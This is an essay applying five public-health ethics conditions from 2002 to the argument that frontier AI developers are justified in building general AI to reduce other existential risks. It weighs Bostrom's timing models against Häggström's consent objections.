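# Five public-health ethics conditions applied to frontier AI development

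## The five conditions of 2002

Public health ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with measures to protect the health of whole populations, such as vaccination, quarantine and disease screening. These measures often help many people while restricting the liberty or invading the privacy of some of them. In 2002, the American ethicist James Childress and nine co-authors proposed an influential set of five conditions for judging when the benefits justify such intrusions: effectiveness, proportionality, necessity, least infringement and public justification.

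A similar conflict arises over artificial intelligence. The companies that train the most capable AI models ("developers" from here on) want to build systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work. One defence of this is that these systems would help prevent other catastrophes, from pandemics to nuclear war. The five conditions offer a way to test this defence, but the result depends heavily on their exact wording, which is weaker in places than their labels suggest.

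### Nine considerations that can conflict

In *Public Health Ethics: Mapping the Terrain* (2002), Childress, Faden and eight colleagues drew a rough map of their field and did not claim to have a finished theory. They wrote for the United States, with its own laws and traditions, and said they were not proposing a universal public health ethic. They started from the view that public health aims at outcomes, so an agency succeeds if the population ends up healthier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* cites them for the view that this aim must be limited by individual rights and by fairness about who carries the burdens.

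The map consists of nine "general moral considerations", the authors' umbrella term for what other writers call values, principles or rules:

- producing benefits;
- avoiding, preventing and removing harms;
- getting the best balance of benefits over harms and other costs (utility);
- sharing benefits and burdens fairly, and giving the public, including those affected, a part in decisions;
- respecting people's autonomous choices, including their liberty of action;
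- protecting privacy and confidentiality;
- keeping promises and commitments;
- disclosing information and speaking truthfully (transparency);
- building and maintaining trust.

Benefit, the prevention of harm and utility provide most of the reasons for public health work. The other six considerations can hinder it, and Childress and colleagues single out justice, autonomy and privacy for particular attention. *An overview of ethical frameworks in public health* (Ten Have, de Beaufort and colleagues, 2010), which compares this framework with five others, interprets it as a division in which three considerations state the goals of public health and may override the other six if the five conditions are met. This is a fair simplification, but Childress and colleagues also allow that any of the nine may limit an agency's actions in some circumstances, and that fairness or trust may also be a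 means to better health.

All nine considerations hold only *prima facie* ("at first sight"), meaning that each is binding unless a stronger moral reason outweighs it in the case at hand. For example, a doctor's duty of confidentiality counts against reporting a patient's infection to the authorities, and it still counts when the danger to other people is great enough to outweigh it. Acting against a consideration *infringes* it whether or not the act is justified, so even a justified quarantine order infringes liberty.

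Childress and colleagues consider two fixed rankings that would avoid this weighing, one in which public health always beats privacy and another in which individual liberty always beats public health, and find neither plausible. They also do not think any algorithm could settle every conflict, since the weight of a consideration depends on its context. A promise, for example, may matter more in one setting than in another. They therefore offer the five conditions only for the kind of conflict that has drawn the most attention in commentary and in law, in which the goals of benefit, harm prevention and utility conflict with other moral commitments.

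### What each condition demands

The condition of *effectiveness* requires a policy's proponents to show that infringing one or more of the considerations "will probably protect public health". They do not have to prove in advance that the policy will succeed, but a policy with little chance of reaching its goal is unjustified, however good the goal is.

Later writers have made the effectiveness condition stricter. *Ethical aspects of directly observed treatment for tuberculosis* (2013), a study of programmes in which someone watches patients take their medicine, interprets effectiveness as public, scientific evidence that a measure will do more good than harm. This goes well beyond the 2002 wording and includes some of the weighing that belongs to proportionality. *Ethical implications of economic compensation for voluntary medical male circumcision* (2022), on paying men to undergo an operation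 that lowers their risk of HIV, notes that the payments worked in pilot studies but might have a different effect in another culture, so programmes need close monitoring after they begin.

*Proportionality* requires that a policy's probable health benefits outweigh the considerations it infringes. The comparison includes everything good and bad about the policy, including any undesirable side effects. Childress and colleagues supply no common unit for this comparison, and could hardly have done so given what they say about weights and context.

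Even an effective and proportionate policy fails the *necessity* condition if a less troubling policy would achieve the same goal. Proponents of the more troubling policy carry the burden of moral proof. They don't have to demonstrate that the policy is necessary, but they must believe in good faith that it is and give "supportable reasons" for the belief. In many contexts, they need not try the alternatives first. Here too, later users have asked for more. Allen and Selgelid (2017) report in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* that the bioethicist David Resnik, writing about bans on trans fats, put "substantial scientific evidence" into his version of the condition.

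The ten authors did not fully agree about necessity. In a note, they call it probably the most controversial of the five conditions and say that some of them find the word too strong. But they agreed on its purpose. An agency that considered only effectiveness and proportionality would be following a purely utilitarian strategy, choosing whatever gives the best balance of good and bad results. Necessity gives liberty, privacy and other moral considerations some force of their own before those results are weighed.

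Under *least infringement*, even a policy that passes these tests should infringe as little as it can. An agency that restricts autonomy should look for the least restrictive alternative, and one that intrudes on privacy should look for the least intrusive. An agency that breaks confidentiality should disclose only the information that the goal requires, and only to the people who need it. The authors remark that this condition could be seen as a corollary of necessity, and Allen and Selgelid argue that the two are one condition.

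*Public justification* requires an agency that believes it is infringing a moral consideration to explain and justify the infringement, "whenever possible", to the relevant parties, including the people affected. For government policies, the reasons must be ones that citizens "in principle" could find acceptable. This is a weaker test than consent, because a policy can meet it even if some citizens reject the policy. In the paper, the duty rests on respect for citizens as equals, the need for trust, and accountability. A broader duty of public accountability requires agencies to seek the views of affected people while they are still forming the policy. In rare cases, an agency may temporarily withhold some information, for instance where national security is at stake, the data are unreliable, or publicity about a cluster of suicides might do harm.

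Childress and colleagues present the five conditions as an aid to judging particular cases and give no scoring system. Ten Have and colleagues looked for step-by-step analytic tools in each of the six frameworks they reviewed and found none in this one. Still, Childress and colleagues build one condition on another, which implies that a policy should pass all five, and Allen and Selgelid read the framework that way. A very large benefit might satisfy the proportionality condition, but the policy's proponents would still have to look for a less troubling way to achieve the same benefit.

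### Tuberculosis and HIV screening

The paper's example concerns people with tuberculosis, who must complete their treatment to be cured. A health department could offer patients incentives to finish treatment, or it could forcibly detain them until they do. All else being equal, incentives have priority, and anyone who prefers detention has to explain why it is necessary.

Allen and Selgelid argue from this example that "necessary" cannot mean "the only possible way", because both policies would work. Detention fails the condition because its restriction of liberty is avoidable. They also take the phrase "all other things being equal" to cover how well the policies work. If detention cured more patients than incentives did, the necessity condition as stated in 2002 would therefore not determine which policy to choose. This is a real gap, since alternatives seldom work equally well in practice.

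Childress and colleagues discuss HIV screening at greater length, sorting programmes by whether they are universal or selective and whether they are voluntary or mandatory. Under the five conditions, selective programmes are preferable to universal ones, and voluntary programmes to mandatory ones, but only if the milder programme will achieve the goal. Universal HIV screening fails, in their view, even if it is voluntary. Mandatory screening of donated blood, organs, sperm and ova passes easily.

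HIV testing of pregnant women was the hard case. Before doctors had an effective treatment for HIV or knew of a drug that could protect the child, some people called for mandatory testing, especially in communities they considered high-risk. Opponents defeated these calls by arguing that the policy would unjustifiably violate autonomy, privacy and justice, and Childress and colleagues judge that it met none of the five conditions. Researchers then established that zidovudine (AZT) could interrupt transmission from mother to child. Testing could now help protect the child, and the balance of the argument shifted towards some form of screening.

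The discovery shifted the dispute to which kind of programme to have, without making mandatory testing the obvious answer. Utility and efficiency favoured mandatory screening in high-risk communities, while liberty, privacy and justice favoured offering a voluntary test to all pregnant women. Childress and colleagues lean towards the voluntary approach in cases like this. They contrast "imposing community", or compelling people to take a test, with "expressing community", or supporting people, protecting their confidentiality and earning enough trust that taking the test becomes a reasonable choice. Other things being equal, they give priority to expressing community. A new fact about effectiveness can therefore reopen a question that had looked closed without settling whether the conditions of necessity and least infringement are met.

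### Where the conditions come from

The idea of a duty that binds but can give way comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who set it out in 1930. Childress used it long before the public health paper. *Just-War Theories* (Childress, 1978) contrasts Ross's kind of duty with an absolute duty, which nothing can override, and with a rule of thumb, which does not bind at all. It then uses Ross's idea to explain the traditional tests for a just war. Injuring and killing people is prima facie wrong, so anyone who wants to justify a war bears a heavy burden of proof, and the traditional tests are the questions that person has to answer.

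He thought the point applied well beyond war. Political Theology's *James Childress and the Presumption Against War* recounts that his doctoral work was on how civil disobedience can be justified, and that he wanted to know why tests much like those for war kept turning up in arguments about disobedience, boycotts and the killing of tyrants. He concluded that all of these sacrifice one prima facie duty to another. Whenever that happens, people need to know whether they have a just cause and proper intentions, whether they can reasonably hope to succeed, whether the good will balance the evil, and whether another course would avoid the sacrifice.

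The questions about success, balance and other courses closely resemble effectiveness, proportionality and necessity. The remaining two conditions, minimising an infringement and justifying it to the people it affects, are similar in spirit to Childress's 1978 view that a duty leaves "moral traces" (the philosopher Robert Nozick's phrase) even when a stronger duty outweighs it. Someone who has to break a promise for good reason should still explain the situation, apologise and perhaps make up for it later.

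The five conditions resemble the just-war tests, but the record does not establish that they were derived from them. The notes to the 2002 paper do not cite the just-war article, and if both lists drew on Ross, that would explain the resemblance just as well. The lists also differ, because just-war theory traditionally requires a legitimate authority to make the decision and none of the five conditions corresponds to that requirement.

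Childress and colleagues compare their conditions to two others. One is a parallel list in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the textbook by Tom Beauchamp and Childress, whose fifth edition had appeared the year before. They call it another version of the same conditions. The other is strict scrutiny, the test that US courts apply when, for instance, a law touches a fundamental liberty. The government must then demonstrate that it has a "compelling interest", that its methods are strictly necessary and that it has chosen the least restrictive alternative. Childress and colleagues say only that some of their conditions are quite similar to these. The legal test is harder to pass, because they require only a good-faith belief, with supportable reasons, that a measure is necessary, which falls well short of demonstrating strict necessity. Allen and Selgelid guess that the conditions may also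 have been influenced by the Siracusa Principles on when states may limit human rights, which likewise require necessity and rule out means more restrictive than the aim requires.

### Existential risk, general AI and the claim under test

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never regain those prospects. General AI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, including the more powerful systems often called superintelligence.

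The risk-reduction claim is that building general AI is warranted because it would reduce existential risks from other sources. It raises roughly the kind of conflict for which Childress and colleagues wrote their conditions, between preventing a very great harm and respecting fairness and the autonomy of people who would bear the technology's risks without having chosen them. But the ten authors were writing about disease, and no published work appears to have tested the risk-reduction claim against their five conditions. Applying the conditions to AI therefore extends the 2002 framework, and Childress and colleagues are not responsible for the verdict.

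## The case for building general AI to reduce other existential risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that not building general AI is also risky, though critics of the technology often treat it as the safe option. He is replying in part to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom writes that one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people already die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Without general AI, humanity would still face other existential risks, which he thinks will probably grow as other powerful technologies appear.

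### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares AI development to heart surgery, whereas some opponents compare it to Russian roulette, a game nobody needs to play. A patient with advanced coronary disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, but that chance gradually rises and the daily risks add up. A bypass operation carries a much larger risk over a few hours but offers many more years of life if it succeeds. The analogy allows for waiting, because whether and when to operate depends partly on how soon a more skilful surgeon might become available.

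Bostrom claims that sufficiently advanced AI could remove or reduce many other risks to civilisation. If it were aligned, meaning it reliably pursued the goals people intended, it could advise leaders on the consequences of major decisions, help states coordinate to avoid war, and counter new biological weapons.

His models, however, estimate how long people now alive can expect to live. He calls this a "person-affecting" perspective because it counts only the interests of existing people. An "impersonal" perspective would also count future generations and make existential risk a central concern, but he leaves that for later work. Most of the gain in his models comes from medicine that halts ageing, which is why his simplest calculation favours building superintelligence even at a very high risk of annihilation.

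This limits how far the paper supports the risk-reduction claim. Deaths from ageing are a terrible loss, but they don't threaten humanity's survival, because new generations replace the old. The 170,000 daily deaths are a reason to want cures, and would be just as strong a reason if there were no other existential risks. The two perspectives can also favour opposite policies. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper showed that, from the impersonal perspective, even very long delays to technology could be best if they lowered existential risk. He adds that his new analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy.

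### Why take a large risk once?

The argument that bears directly on extinction distinguishes two kinds of risk. *Background risk* is the yearly existential risk from sources other than AI, and it accumulates for as long as it lasts. *Transition risk* is the one-off existential risk of creating general AI. Other writers call them state risk and step risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that the background risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year. The risk is then about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. If the yearly risk never falls, a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. Now suppose that creating general AI carries a transition risk of 10% but ends the background risk if it goes well. Creating it would then be about as dangerous as living without it for 105 years. Anyone who cares about humanity's prospects over a longer period than that has a reason to accept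 the transition risk.

This reasoning assumes that general AI would end or severely cut the background risk, and that nothing else would. The second assumption is open to doubt. Bostrom cites a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils" in which it can already build technologies that could destroy it but is still too poor to spend much of its income guarding against them. Aschenbrenner argues that faster economic growth could shorten this period and so improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raised the risk at first. His argument supports the general idea of accepting more danger now to leave a dangerous period sooner, but it also suggests that background risk could fall as societies grow richer, with or without general AI.

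Even if building general AI is better than never building it, waiting may be better still. Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by D. Binder in which the best time to launch comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Let *h* be the yearly background risk and *p*(*t*) the transition risk if the launch happens in year *t*. The chance of surviving both is then

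e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

Delay lowers the first factor and, if safety research is making progress, raises the second. Waiting improves the chance of survival as long as another year increases the chance of a safe launch by a greater proportion than *h*. In the example above, launching now gives a 90% chance of survival. If a year of research would reduce the transition risk from 10% to 9%, waiting gives 0.999 × 91%, or about 90.9%. There is therefore reason to wait if the background risk is low, and to hurry only if it is high.

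The case for hurrying is stronger if some of the other dangers are also one-off risks that lie ahead. For example, a new biotechnology might carry a 5% risk of extinction when it arrives, and general AI a 10% risk. If the biotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both transitions, and the chance of doing so is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. If general AI comes first and then makes the biotechnology safe, the chance is 90%. But hurrying leaves less time for safety research. If it pushed the transition risk of general AI above 14.5%, the advantage of having general AI first would disappear. A society could also get the better order by slowing the biotechnology instead of rushing AI.

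### An exit from the nuclear age

A more urgent version of the case starts from the existing danger of nuclear war. Since 1945, people have had weapons that might destroy civilisation. A financial crash or a failed harvest does not itself threaten humanity's survival, but it can make a war more likely, and a war can escalate to a nuclear exchange. In 1983 alone, a Soviet officer had to decide whether a warning of incoming missiles was false, and Moscow seriously considered whether a NATO exercise was cover for an attack. On this view, if the yearly risk does not fall, an accident or a misjudgement will eventually cause disaster.

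There are two ways to reduce the risk of war between rival states. The first is gradual social change. Conquest brings less wealth when wealth comes from education and technology rather than land, and trade ties national elites together. This seemed to be working for about 25 years after the Cold War, but since the mid-2010s one-man rule has returned in China, Russia has invaded Ukraine, and North Korea has developed its nuclear arsenal. People who find the gradual route too fragile look to technology instead. They argue that a general AI could forecast the results of policies better than any government can and propose settlements that human negotiators would miss. Rival states might come to trust it because it would have no nationality. They conclude that anyone who wants to ban general AI should offer another way to reduce the risk of war.

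That demand is fair, and "do nothing" is a poor answer to it, but the argument covers less than it seems to. Survivors might rebuild even after a nuclear war, so the existential risk may be much smaller than the chance of a war. It is also hard to see why rivals would trust an AI that one of them, or a company based in one of them, would probably control. Someone who accepts the whole argument could still choose ten more years of nuclear danger to gain ten more years of AI safety research.

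### What developers claim

When developers explain why their work is worth the risk, they tend to mix the claim that general AI would reduce other existential risks with two separate claims: that it would bring other benefits, such as cures, and that a careful developer is better than a careless one.

In October 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", according to Reuters' *AI benefits warrant accepting some risks, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*. The bad things he listed were major hacks, scams and misuse, and he was arguing for broad public access to AI and against leaving it to a single laboratory. But The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reports that in the same interview he said he would not "accept really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control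 to AI.

Altman was just as firm in an interview with Fortune, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. He called a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade unacceptable and said that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. He also said that no laboratory had solved alignment. These statements are consistent only if he thinks the danger is well below 10% even with alignment unsolved, or trusts OpenAI to stop in time. Either way, his defence differs from Bostrom's argument that a high risk could be worth taking, because Altman denies that OpenAI is taking one.

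Altman mostly names benefits other than safety. He told Fortune that he expected large effects in energy, biotechnology and materials science, and perhaps eventually cures for all diseases. Asked why he had started OpenAI, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that making general AI "a net good force in the world" would be one of the most positive things anyone could ever do. That could include protection from pandemics or war, but he did not say so.

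Anthropic, a rival developer whose founders came from OpenAI, puts more weight on caution. Its certificate of incorporation, reproduced in Willison (2026), gives its purpose as to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023), the company believed that it could not lead on safety through theory alone and had to build advanced models. It took a similar line in its October 2026 IPO prospectus, which, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, suggests that Anthropic is the company best placed to deal with AI risk.

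Of these statements, the prospectus also comes closest to making the risk-reduction claim. As The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* paraphrases it, Anthropic says that AI poses great threats that only AI can confront. But because those threats come from AI itself, a system that countered them would reduce a danger that AI developers had helped to create. That would not show that humanity is safer than it would have been without general AI. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) also quotes the company's warning that it cannot assure investors that it will achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity.

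The claim about careful developers concerns who should build general AI, and it is persuasive mainly if somebody is going to build it anyway. Altman and Anthropic draw different lessons from it. In TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, Altman says AI could go badly wrong if humans lose control of it or if one person, company or country gains far too much power. He prefers several competing efforts for that reason. Someone who accepts Anthropic's reasoning might worry that each extra competitor makes it harder for careful developers to slow down.

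Developers concede the transition risk exists. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement calls for reducing the AI risk and does not present AI as a remedy for the other two.

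In these statements, Altman and Anthropic base their public case on general benefits and on being careful, while Bostrom, an academic, makes the risk-reduction claim explicitly. This doesn't show that developers reject the claim, since interviewers choose the questions in an interview, and a company writes a prospectus to sell shares and warn investors of risks. The strongest version of the claim therefore has to be pieced together from arguments that developers have not clearly adopted.

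### The premises of the risk-reduction claim

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions that guests expressed on Lex Fridman's podcast. It compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk from AI with 106 pessimistic ones and found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about matters such as how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

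This suggests that evidence could settle much of the dispute. But podcast guests who talk mostly about science and technology may have little reason to discuss consent or fairness. Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left their value judgements unstated more often than any other kind of premise, and applying the five conditions makes those judgements explicit.

Few people would deny that humanity faces some existential risk without general AI. To get from there to the conclusion that building it is warranted, a developer needs five further premises, each of which falls under one of the conditions:

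1. General AI would probably reduce existential risks from other sources (effectiveness).
2. The reduction, together with any other benefits that properly count, outweighs the transition risk, the side effects and the infringements of autonomy and fairness (proportionality).
3. No less troubling course, such as better treaties or more limited kinds of AI, would reduce those risks equally well (necessity).
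4. The developer is building general AI in the way that infringes autonomy, fairness and the other moral considerations as little as possible (least infringement).
5. The developer has explained the risk to the people who bear it and justified it with reasons that they could in principle accept (public justification).

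## The case against imposing the risk

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares an AI company's decision to release a powerful new model with a taxi driver's offer to jump the gap in a lifting canal bridge. The jump would save the family in the taxi five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström grants that the model could do far more good than saving five minutes. But its release puts eight billion lives at stake, nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of disaster, and the company, unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people it puts at risk.

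The strongest case against the risk-reduction claim centres on the missing question. A developer that builds general AI exposes everyone to some risk of death without their consent. On this view, expecting more good than harm is not enough to justify doing so.

Some prominent opponents don't rely on consent. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim as a forecast that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they dream of the futures the technology could bring, and that Yudkowsky spent several years trying to hasten it before he saw that alignment would not happen automatically. They call "now or never" a false choice, because humanity could take the time to do the job properly. If they are right about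 the odds, the risk-reduction claim fails on the probabilities alone. The consent objection matters most if they are wrong and the risk is perhaps 2% or 10%, with large benefits.

### What development infringes, and for whom

Of the nine considerations in the 2002 paper, a developer can most easily cite producing benefits and maximising utility in its favour. Preventing harm counts both for and against the developer, since general AI might remove some dangers while adding another. The people at risk include those who never use the developer's products, and a catastrophe would also prevent later generations from existing.

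Imposing the risk most clearly infringes autonomy. A person can refuse to use a chatbot but can't opt out of the consequences if its makers lose control of a much more powerful system. Still, Childress and colleagues warn against assuming that respect for autonomy requires consent in every public health context. The developer has to justify imposing the risk without consent, but the lack of consent doesn't settle whether it can.

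Extinction would kill everyone, so the risk falls fairly evenly, although the young have more years to lose and the gravely ill have more to gain from a quick cure. The larger unfairness is in who decides. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) first identifies who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision, and then looks for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. With general AI, everyone is exposed, but the decision is made by a few company leaders who are also among the people most likely to profit, which looks like a problematic combination.

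The public has had little part in the decision. Häggström points out that this would matter even if nobody died, because general AI would probably upend every part of the labour market. He thinks proceeding without clear democratic consent is an injustice, and that real consent would require well-informed voters and elections fought largely over AI risk.

The record on honesty is mixed. In 2023, Altman publicly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25%. Both statements were frank, but warning people about a risk is different from asking whether they accept it. Häggström also recalls the charge that Altman was "not consistently candid". As for trust, he traces the founding of OpenAI partly to distrust of DeepMind, and that of Anthropic and xAI to distrust of OpenAI. If the people closest to the technology don't trust one another with it, the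 public has little reason to trust whichever of them succeeds first.

Privacy and promise-keeping matter less here. A developer might train its models on personal data or abandon a safety commitment, but neither makes general AI an existential risk. A developer can also avoid dishonesty. Infringements of autonomy and public participation are harder to avoid because they arise whenever a company creates this risk on its own authority, even if it otherwise behaves well.

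### Conduct that puts others at risk

In a part of their paper about paternalism, Childress and colleagues include a chart inspired by John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. It classifies an action as voluntary if the person is competent, adequately informed and free of controlling influences. An action is self-regarding if its bad effects fall mainly on the person who acts, and other-regarding if they fall mainly on others. The authors draw different conclusions about when society may step in:

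| | Self-regarding | Other-regarding |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Coercion is very hard to justify | Society may intervene, by coercion if need be, to prevent serious risk to others |
| **Non-voluntary** | Intervention is easy to justify | Society may intervene, by coercion if need be, to prevent serious risk to others |

In Mill's sense, exposing adults to a risk is not other-regarding if they accept it with "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". A developer acts voluntarily, but its conduct is other-regarding if its system might kill people who never agreed to the risk. Bostrom's surgery analogy is weak on this point because it assumes a patient who chooses the operation.

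The chart also changes who takes the place of the health agency. In most of the 2002 paper, an agency restricts people's liberty and must justify it. Here, the developer is more like the person whose conduct endangers others, and a government that restrained it would be more like the agency.

To justify restraining a developer, a government would also have to show more than some adverse effect on other people. Childress and colleagues say the effect must be serious enough to warrant overriding someone's liberty. Their example is motorcycle helmets. If the distress of observers and rescue crews counts as harm to others, almost any restriction can be presented as protecting someone else. A substantial risk of extinction is clearly serious enough, so a developer that objects to restraint on these grounds has to argue that the risk is small.

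### The trouble with a strict right

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of a rights-violating harm would still violate someone's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains why the strictest answer, that any chance at all would, fails. If my right not to be killed by you also forbade anything you did that raised my chance of dying, you could not drive a car in the town where I live. A strict duty never to increase other people's risk would also make ordinary life impossible.

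Nozick thought it hard to defend the natural response of permitting risks below some threshold probability. In the tradition he was discussing, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. If a certain harm violates rights however small it is, it is unclear why a risk of harm should have to reach some minimum probability to do so.

A threshold for AI also has a practical problem, because risk accumulates across releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

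Requiring everyone's actual consent doesn't work either, since any resident could then veto all driving in town. Häggström accepts that giving each person a veto would effectively prohibit projects that affect many people, while anything less would leave some of them unable to opt out. He therefore thinks the medical idea of informed consent fits such projects poorly, and asks for collective, democratic consent instead.

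The usual solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Hansson, is to treat the right not to be put at risk by others as prima facie, meaning that everyone has it but it can often be overridden. Hansson holds that one person may expose another to a risk if both take part in a fair system of sharing risks and benefits, and the system leaves the exposed person better off. Drivers endanger one another, for instance, but each may drive in return. The exchange can also involve different kinds of risk and benefit, so someone who never drives may still gain from ambulances and deliveries. Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019), in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*, add that Hansson's approach considers whether people accept the risk and how much they can influence it.

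### AI development as a fair practice

Current AI development fits this description badly. Almost nobody outside a few companies could train a frontier model, so people can't impose a similar risk in return. Even if a developer's leaders and their families would die too, that gives other people neither a benefit nor a say, just as passengers gain neither because their taxi driver would also die in a crash.

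Compensation would also be impossible after human extinction, because no one would be left to pay or receive it. When a driver kills someone, by contrast, a court can order compensation and an insurer can pay the family.

It is less clear whether the practice works to each exposed person's advantage, and this creates a difficulty for the risk-reduction claim. In the earlier illustration, the background risk is 0.1% a year and the transition risk is 10%. Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left to live, over which the background risk adds up to about 3.9%. A successful general AI would remove that risk, but only after exposing the person to a 10% risk of catastrophe. The exchange improves humanity's chances over any period longer than about 105 years, but it more than doubles the risk during the average person's remaining lifetime.

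The result depends on the numbers. If the background risk were 0.3% a year, or about 11% over 40 years, the same person would gain slightly. A developer could also count other benefits. In Bostrom's simplest model, superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, so launching it increases expected lifespan as long as the risk of annihilation is below about 97%. On those assumptions, the people exposed would gain a great deal on average, but mostly from halting ageing, which is a different reason for building general AI. The gain would also have to reach everyone who bore the risk.

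A developer could move closer to a fair practice by submitting to democratic control and sharing the gains widely. Promising large benefits while keeping control of the decision would not be enough.

### Häggström's reply to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström argues that such calculations also leave out much of what people want. He cares about future generations, whom Bostrom's models set aside, and suspects that most people would flatly refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

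A defender of the calculation could say that these people misunderstand their own interests. Häggström calls that paternalism, and says he could not support it at anything like a 95% risk of killing everyone. Childress and colleagues would probably be wary of it too. They consider coercing competent adults for their own good very hard to justify, and harder still when the measure threatens people's core values.

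Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, an omission he thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". He says that developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for unanimity.

He also anticipates the defence that Bostrom was only working out what one moral perspective implies. He replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish that analysis first and leaving future generations for later. This is a fair point about influence, but it doesn't show that the calculations are wrong.

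Under the majority proposal, if 60% of the world agreed, more than three billion people would still face a risk they had not accepted. Häggström's standard is therefore better understood as a demand for a legitimate collective decision than as a protection for each individual. His claim about what most people would refuse is a guess, though a plausible one.

### Who has to justify what

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues from evolution that general intelligence itself may be the source of danger, so even a well-aligned AI could inherit it. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has already invented several ways to destroy itself, whereas horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without doing so. Klotz then appeals to the precautionary principle, which in its strongest form holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against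 serious or irreversible harm. He argues that those who would build general AI must therefore show that its risks are manageable, but says explicitly that he is not calling for prohibition.

The evolutionary evidence is weak. Humans are a single case, and comparing them with horseshoe crabs ignores the many species without general intelligence that died out. But the burden of proof doesn't depend on that evidence, because anyone who infringes a prima facie duty has to explain why. Klotz and Häggström, however, set a higher standard than the 2002 paper. Häggström wants developers to demonstrate convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system, while Childress and colleagues ask for a probable benefit and supportable reasons.

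The best reply to these arguments is that people never agreed to the risks of a world without general AI either. Nobody asked whether they accepted nuclear arsenals or the risk of engineered pandemics, and there is no safe baseline to return to. A ban on general AI might also deny a cure to a dying patient who would gladly accept AI's risks to get it. If everyone could veto any policy that left them at risk, they could veto both building general AI and not building it.

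This rules out an absolute right of veto, but it doesn't give the choice to a developer. The right Hansson describes protects people against risks from other people's actions, and a company that declines to build general AI does not create the danger of nuclear war. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling stranger just because the stranger's disease is also dangerous. The difference between creating a risk and failing to remove one matters less for a government, which has a duty to protect its citizens from war and disease. A private company would have to explain why it had acquired that duty and the authority that goes with it.

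## Whether conditions written for health agencies fit a private company

A developer might reply that the five conditions are the wrong test. Childress and colleagues wrote them for bodies that protect public health in the United States, but nobody appointed the developer to protect anyone, and the risk it creates extends to every country. The conditions were also meant for conflicts between health and values such as liberty or privacy, whereas the harm a developer hopes to prevent competes with another harm. People who judge actions only by their results may also see no reason to require more of a developer than a good balance of benefit over harm.

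Only some of these objections help the developer. If a company owes the public less than a health agency does, the conditions are too strict for it. But they may be too lenient for a company that lacks an agency's authority, because they were written for bodies that already have it.

### Earlier borrowings from public health

Wagner, Doerr and Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, recommend public health ethics as a set of tools for AI. They think US policymakers rely too heavily on notice and individual consent, which come from relationships between doctors and patients or researchers and participants. AI affects whole populations, and public health ethics developed to handle conflicts between individual and collective interests.

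Wagner and colleagues knew of no deliberate use of a public health perspective in developing AI governance. A review they cite identified 78 themes in 638 voluntary frameworks for AI, five of them about health and none about public health. Their own proposal doesn't use the five conditions, and it sets aside existential threats to focus on effects such as widening health inequality. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) comes closer to the conditions. It proposes that institutions show evidence of a system's benefits, ask whether less intrusive alternatives could achieve them, and examine who bears the errors and burdens. But it addresses systems that infer people's personal attributes, a much smaller matter than extinction.

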